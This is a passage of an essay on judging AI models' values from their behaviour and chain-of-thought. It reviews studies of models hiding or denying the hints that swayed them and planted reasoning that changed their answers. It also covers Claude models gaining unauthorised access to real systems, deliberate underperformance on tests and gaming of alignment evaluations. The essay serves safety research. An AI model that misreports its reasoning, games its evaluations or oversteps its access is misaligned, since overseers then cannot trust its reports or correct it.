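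The researchers then put the true probability into the prompt. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, the earlier cost estimates should have predicted how much their decisions improved. But the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was slightly negative, at −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers also used new costs, estimated from the decisions the models made after seeing the probability. The models now acted as if deferring had become more costly, so seeing the probability seemed to affect their wants as well as their beliefs.

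A second comparison makes it doubtful that the models' wants had changed. The researchers also gave the models their own earlier estimates, which should have added no information, and the implied costs shifted again. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the best choice given the probabilities and the costs estimated for each condition.

| Model | No probability in prompt | Own estimate in prompt | True probability in prompt |
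|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The most likely explanation is that seeing a number changed how the models decided. They may have followed a rough rule such as "when in doubt, defer" until they were given a number, and then weighed the costs instead. Armstrong and Mindermann would assign this kind of change to the planner. Random error in the models' estimates probably isn't the cause, since adding noise of about 10 per cent changed the original cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. But the probability a model states in one conversation may still differ from the one it uses to make a decision in another.

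### Designing a better test

The test needs a fact that should change the agent's behaviour if it has one want but not if it has another. Suppose a hospital assistant keeps recommending a sedative, and we don't know whether it is trying to help patients sleep or to keep the ward quiet. Researchers could tell it that the drug makes patients lie still without helping them sleep and, in a separate run, that the patients have moved to soundproof rooms. If it wants patients to sleep, only the first fact should change its advice. If it wants quiet, only the second should. If it ignores both, it may be following a habit, or it may not believe what it has been told.

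Researchers could check the last possibility with truth probes, or change the belief more thoroughly by training the model on documents that assert the new fact. But such documents can also change a model's character, and on some versions of desire as belief, learning what is good would change what the model wants. Geng and colleagues also found signs that a text's tone could shift a model's position more than its information did, so a neutral hospital record would be better than an article condemning the drug. Researchers should also include a control record of similar length and tone about something irrelevant.

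Behaviour is harder to interpret when an assistant suspects it is being tested. An assistant that wants a quiet ward may then stop recommending the sedative because it knows what a good nurse would do. Its answer would match that of an assistant that cared about patients. This is a realistic concern, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised the blackmail test described earlier.

The assistant's suspicion that it is being tested is itself a belief, though, so researchers can vary it too. They could put the same fact about the sedative in an obvious examination question and in a long, untidy set of ward records. If the assistant gives up the drug only in the examination, it probably wants to pass more than it wants patients to sleep. If it gives up the drug in both, that is good evidence of concern for patients only if it believed nobody was testing it when it read the ward records.

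## What stated reasoning shows about values

Reading a hospital assistant's chain of thought seems to be an easier way to learn what it wants. If the assistant wrote "the ward will be quieter" before recommending a sedative, researchers might conclude that it wanted a quieter ward.

How much a stated reason shows about an agent's values depends on its role. It might be part of the process that produced the decision, as when a nurse works out a dose on paper and then gives that dose. It might be a report of a process that happened elsewhere, as when a driver explains afterwards why he braked. Or it might be a justification written for its readers, like the reasons in a bank's letter refusing a loan. The same statement can have more than one of these roles.

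If the sentence helps produce the action, changing it should change the action. Researchers could delete the remark about quiet and let the assistant continue from there. If it no longer recommended the drug, it had treated quiet as a reason, which is what Scanlon would want to know. A Humean would still ask what made quiet attractive to the assistant, and the text might not contain the answer.

An agent's report of why it acted is evidence of its values only if the agent knows why. To check, researchers have to change the cause of the action without telling the agent and see whether its report changes too. A justification is mainly evidence of what the agent expects its readers to accept. An honest official and a corrupt one may justify a decision with the same letter, because both know the rules. But justifications can affect conduct, since people who must give acceptable reasons sometimes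 drop a plan when they can't think of any.

### People who give the wrong reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report why they acted. They asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen by the knit or the sheerness. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out their own reasons much as an onlooker would, from general ideas about what makes people do things. Psychologists call this sincere invention of reasons confabulation.

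In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, even counting cases where they said later that something had seemed wrong. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had originally picked wore none. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

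In 2012 Hall and colleagues tested people's moral opinions with a questionnaire that secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it fluently. A good argument for a moral position is therefore weak evidence that the speaker held it a few minutes earlier, at least on questions the speaker doesn't care much about.

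The main criticism of the stocking study is that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position could have affected the shoppers' choices through their judgements of quality. If shoppers looked from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, they would choose the right-hand pair most often while still thinking about knit and sheerness. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people are fairly good at saying what is on their minds while they solve a problem, but much worse at explaining the causes of their behaviour later.

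### Hints that models use without mentioning them

A chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud than like a later explanation, so on Ericsson and Simon's view it might be fairly accurate. In 2025 Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both much weaker than today's best models. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or a line of false metadata that contained the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

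Claude mentioned 25 per cent of the hints it had used, and R1 mentioned 39 per cent. Some hints told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. When the models used these more troubling hints, Claude mentioned them 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because the chains of thought that left hints out were longer on average than those that mentioned them.

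In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings they admitted it in less than 2 per cent of cases. They often argued for the wrong answer instead. For example, a model given a hint that fish increases cancer risk might argue at length that it does, without mentioning the hint.

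The rewarded models come close to writing justifications, since their text supports an answer they had another reason to give. But they weren't necessarily trying to fool anyone. The training rewarded only the final answer, so it didn't encourage them to write down why they chose it.

### What happens when someone asks

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4 per cent. The rate of spontaneous mentions ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding a Qwen model that had a higher rate but completed only 57 trials.

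Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out of their explanations. The 20.7 per cent figure makes these omissions look worse than they are, because it includes hints that had no effect. In the main experiment, the models chose the hinted answer only about 22 per cent of the time. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product, although a tag in the question marked a different answer as verified. When asked later, it said it had noticed the tag and ignored it. Leaving the tag out of its original explanation was not misleading, because the tag hadn't influenced the answer.

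A better measure of hidden influence is how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. That happened in 382 (10 per cent) of the 3,819 main trials in which the instructions didn't tell models to look for hints. Even this figure is probably too high, because a model might sometimes have made the same mistake without a hint. When questioned, the models made an admission in 65 of the 382 cases and a denial in the other 317. Since they nearly always said they had seen the hint, they were presumably denying that it had influenced them, as the shoppers denied being influenced by position.

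The 99.4 per cent figure is also doubtful evidence of what the models had noticed. When Mehta told models to check for hints in 220 trials that contained none, they reported finding one 68.2 per cent of the time. Models that so readily report hints that aren't there may also say they saw a hint they hadn't noticed.

The same instruction made models mention every real hint in the main experiment. But in a smaller comparison, it lowered accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and made models follow the misleading hints 53.2 per cent of the time, up from 29.5 per cent. Telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

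Mehta also compared seven kinds of hint in 770 trials with ordinary instructions:

| Hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| A user who is usually correct believes it | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| A textbook gives it | 40.9% | 71.8% |
| A tag marks it as verified | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| An expert marked it | 14.5% | 56.4% |
| A label expresses high confidence in it | 11.8% | 36.4% |
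| 87% of people selected it | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| A system message confirms it | 8.2% | 39.1% |

Here the models' choices reveal more about them than their explanations do. They were about five times as likely to follow the user as to follow the majority. Mehta takes this as a sign that they try to please users. But the hint described this user as usually correct, and giving weight to someone with a good record is reasonable. So the models may have followed the user because they believed the user was reliable, because they wanted to agree with users, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by describing the user as usually wrong and seeing whether the models still agreed.

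### Planting a reason

These experiments changed the question and then looked at the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the reasoning itself by inserting made-up passages into three models' chains of thought. They call this method Thought Injection and used it to collect 45,000 samples. The inserted passages reliably changed the models' answers, so the written reasoning was part of the process that produced those answers.

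The researchers then asked the models to explain their changed answers. In 30,000 follow-up samples, the models failed to disclose the influence of the most extreme planted hints more than 90 per cent of the time, and gave respectable but unrelated explanations instead. The planted passages had changed the models' answers, but the models did not accurately report why. This resembles choice blindness, except that the swapped photographs had played no part in people's original choices.

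Hao and colleagues also found that patterns of internal activity related to sycophancy and deception were strongly active while the models made up these explanations. This could mean that the models knew the real cause and lied about it. But a pattern can also be active because the concept it represents is relevant to the text, as Sofroniew and colleagues found with emotions. A more revealing test would be to suppress the patterns and see whether the models then disclosed the planted passage.

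The reasoning a model writes before it acts is therefore better evidence of why it acted as it did than an explanation it gives afterwards. That reasoning can still be incomplete. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steered towards desperation, it calmly described a shortcut without mentioning the steering, which had made it more likely to cheat.

### Nudges and hidden motives

A model that doesn't mention an influence isn't necessarily hiding a motive. It writes a chain of thought mainly to reach an answer, and mentioning that a professor favours answer C often doesn't help with that. The hint may affect the answer by making the model slightly more likely to recall a fact that supports C, or slightly less likely to recheck a weak step that leads to it.

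Small effects of this kind can add up. Suppose a model weighs nine separate considerations and goes with the majority. If each is equally likely to favour C or D, the model will choose C half the time. If a hint raises the chance that each one favours C from 50 to 60 per cent, the model will choose C about 73 per cent of the time. None of the nine considerations would look out of place to a reader.

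Experiments on a small version of DeepSeek R1 fit this account. Researchers took reasoning that the model had written with a hint in its prompt, copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. In general, the more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The hint's influence had apparently built up in the text, although the text never mentioned the hint. Position may have influenced the shoppers in the same way, through what they thought about the stockings.

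A small influence can bias a decision even when the stated reasoning contains no hostile motive. For example, an applicant's apparent ethnicity might make a model more likely to write that the applicant is too senior for a job. Whether this tendency is one of the model's values depends partly on whether one accepts the surface-account or the layer-account of valuing. On either account, finding it would require changing the applicant's name and comparing the results, because reading the reasoning would not be enough.

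But a model can nudge its reasoning toward an outcome only if it recognises, without writing anything down, which sentences lead there. That may be easy when the outcome is answer C, but it is much harder when the outcome is the success of a plan to falsify a hospital's records over several weeks without anyone noticing. A model would probably have to work through parts of such a plan in writing. A chain of thought is therefore more informative about tasks that the model can't do without one. Anthropic acknowledges that its quiz questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that models might be unable to avoid revealing their real reasons on harder tasks.

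*Unspoken Hints* (2025) gives some support to the idea that models write down what they have to work out. It tested two older models on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. When a user suggested the correct answer outright, Gemini 2 Flash's accuracy rose from 68 to 94 per cent, but it never mentioned the suggestion. When the suggestion was an expression that it had to evaluate first, it mentioned the suggestion 78 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o, the same change raised how often it mentioned the suggestion only from 4 to 14 per cent. The expressions also improved accuracy much less than the plain answers did, so the models may have relied on them less. The results don't show that models write down everything they use.

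Training helps less than one might hope. Anthropic trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting this to make the reasoning more faithful. Faithfulness at first rose by 63 per cent on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another, relative to its starting level, but then levelled off at scores of 28 and 20 per cent despite further training.

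A model can also learn to write reasoning that graders like if its chain of thought affects the rewards they give. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes part of Anthropic's August 2026 report as being about the company exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". This pressure doesn't necessarily make the reasoning false, but it makes a reassuring passage weaker evidence of the model's values.

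### When a want shows up as a belief

A model's reasoning can mislead readers about its values even when the model needs that reasoning and does not write it for show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

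ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic's first analysis of its recent incidents named recklessness and motivated reasoning as possible faults in the models themselves. Motivated reasoning is a tendency to interpret contrary evidence so that an initial hypothesis survives. Both explanations go beyond the simple reading that these were honest mistakes, since the models believed what they had read and attacking a simulated target harms nobody.

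If a model explains away signs that a website is real, its chain of thought will contain the false belief that the site is simulated, and perhaps some poor arguments for it. The model's drive to finish the task may sustain that belief without appearing in the text, so a reader looking for values would see only a factual error. Researchers could test for the drive by giving the model equally ambiguous evidence in cases where believing the site is simulated would make the task harder. A model that is merely bad at weighing evidence should make the same mistake there, while one with a strong drive to finish should become more careful.

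### How much a profession of honesty is worth

Suppose that a developer thinks it equally likely that a model values honesty and that it doesn't. The developer then reads a transcript in which the model explains, without prompting, that it would never deceive a user. An honest model would write this 95 per cent of the time. But a model that doesn't value honesty would also write it 80 per cent of the time, because both have learned how a good assistant talks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model values honesty is now

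(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The developer put the probability at 0.50 before reading the transcript, so the eloquent statement has changed it very little. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two rates, 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. Sincere prose makes no difference unless dishonest models are worse at imitating it.

Suppose the developer starts again from even odds and runs a behavioural test instead. The model makes an error that nobody would discover, and the developer checks whether it tells the user. Honest models pass this test 90 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. If the model passes, the probability that it is honest rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82 per cent. It would take nine independent transcripts to raise the probability as much. In practice even nine would not be enough, because transcripts from one model tend to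 repeat the same habits of speech.

The figures are invented, but the calculation can be extended to other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence, starting from even odds | Rate if the model values honesty | Rate if it does not | Probability that it values honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript professes honesty | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Transcript does not profess honesty | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Model passes the test | 90% | 20% | 82% |
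| Model fails the test | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Model passes, but dishonest models recognise the test half the time | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| No scheme appears in reasoning on a task that would require one | 99% | 30% | 77% |

Reading a model's reasoning is a better way to find problems than to rule them out. Developers therefore have good reason to read transcripts, even though professing good values is almost no evidence of having them. Most models of either kind profess honesty, so one that doesn't stands out, and the probability falls from 50 to 20 per cent, as the second row shows.

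The fifth row assumes that a dishonest model always behaves well when it recognises the test and passes 20 per cent of the time otherwise, so that it passes 60 per cent of the time overall. Most of the test's advantage over the transcript then disappears. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. A developer who doesn't know how often a dishonest model would pass can't calculate how much evidence a pass provides.

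In the last row, the absence of any scheme in the reasoning is good evidence that the model isn't deceitful, because a deceitful model would have had to write one down 70 per cent of the time. On an easy task, where a model could deceive someone without planning, the absence of a scheme would be almost no evidence of this.

A model may also pass the test only because it expects someone to find its errors. To distinguish it from a model that cares about the truth, the developer has to change the first model's belief that someone will find its errors.

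### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers face this problem when they have to say how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Part of its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another part is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their conduct everywhere. The company bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training deliberately designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment.

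In Anthropic's wording, two of these four grounds show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Like several tests of honesty, the grounds could together support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they can fail independently. If a misaligned model recognised tests and behaved well in them, both the assessment of the new models and the good record of the old ones would be weaker evidence. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

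Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

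Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different danger, that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that a resulting catastrophe was very unlikely, because METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation suggested that the model couldn't do it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, which included a small survey of how staff used the model.

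When values are this hard to establish, it makes sense to rely on a model's limited capabilities as evidence that it is safe. An argument that the model can't do enough damage requires no view about its goals. An argument from alignment training requires knowing what goals it will have in situations nobody has tested, and much of the evidence consists of conduct and reasoning that a misaligned model might also produce. A model could fail capability tests on purpose, which Anthropic's report treats as a danger, but it would need considerable skill at deception to hide its abilities consistently while doing useful work every day. The greater weakness of the capability argument is that it becomes less convincing with each more capable model. A developer who has relied on it will then need the evidence about values that METR found inadequate.
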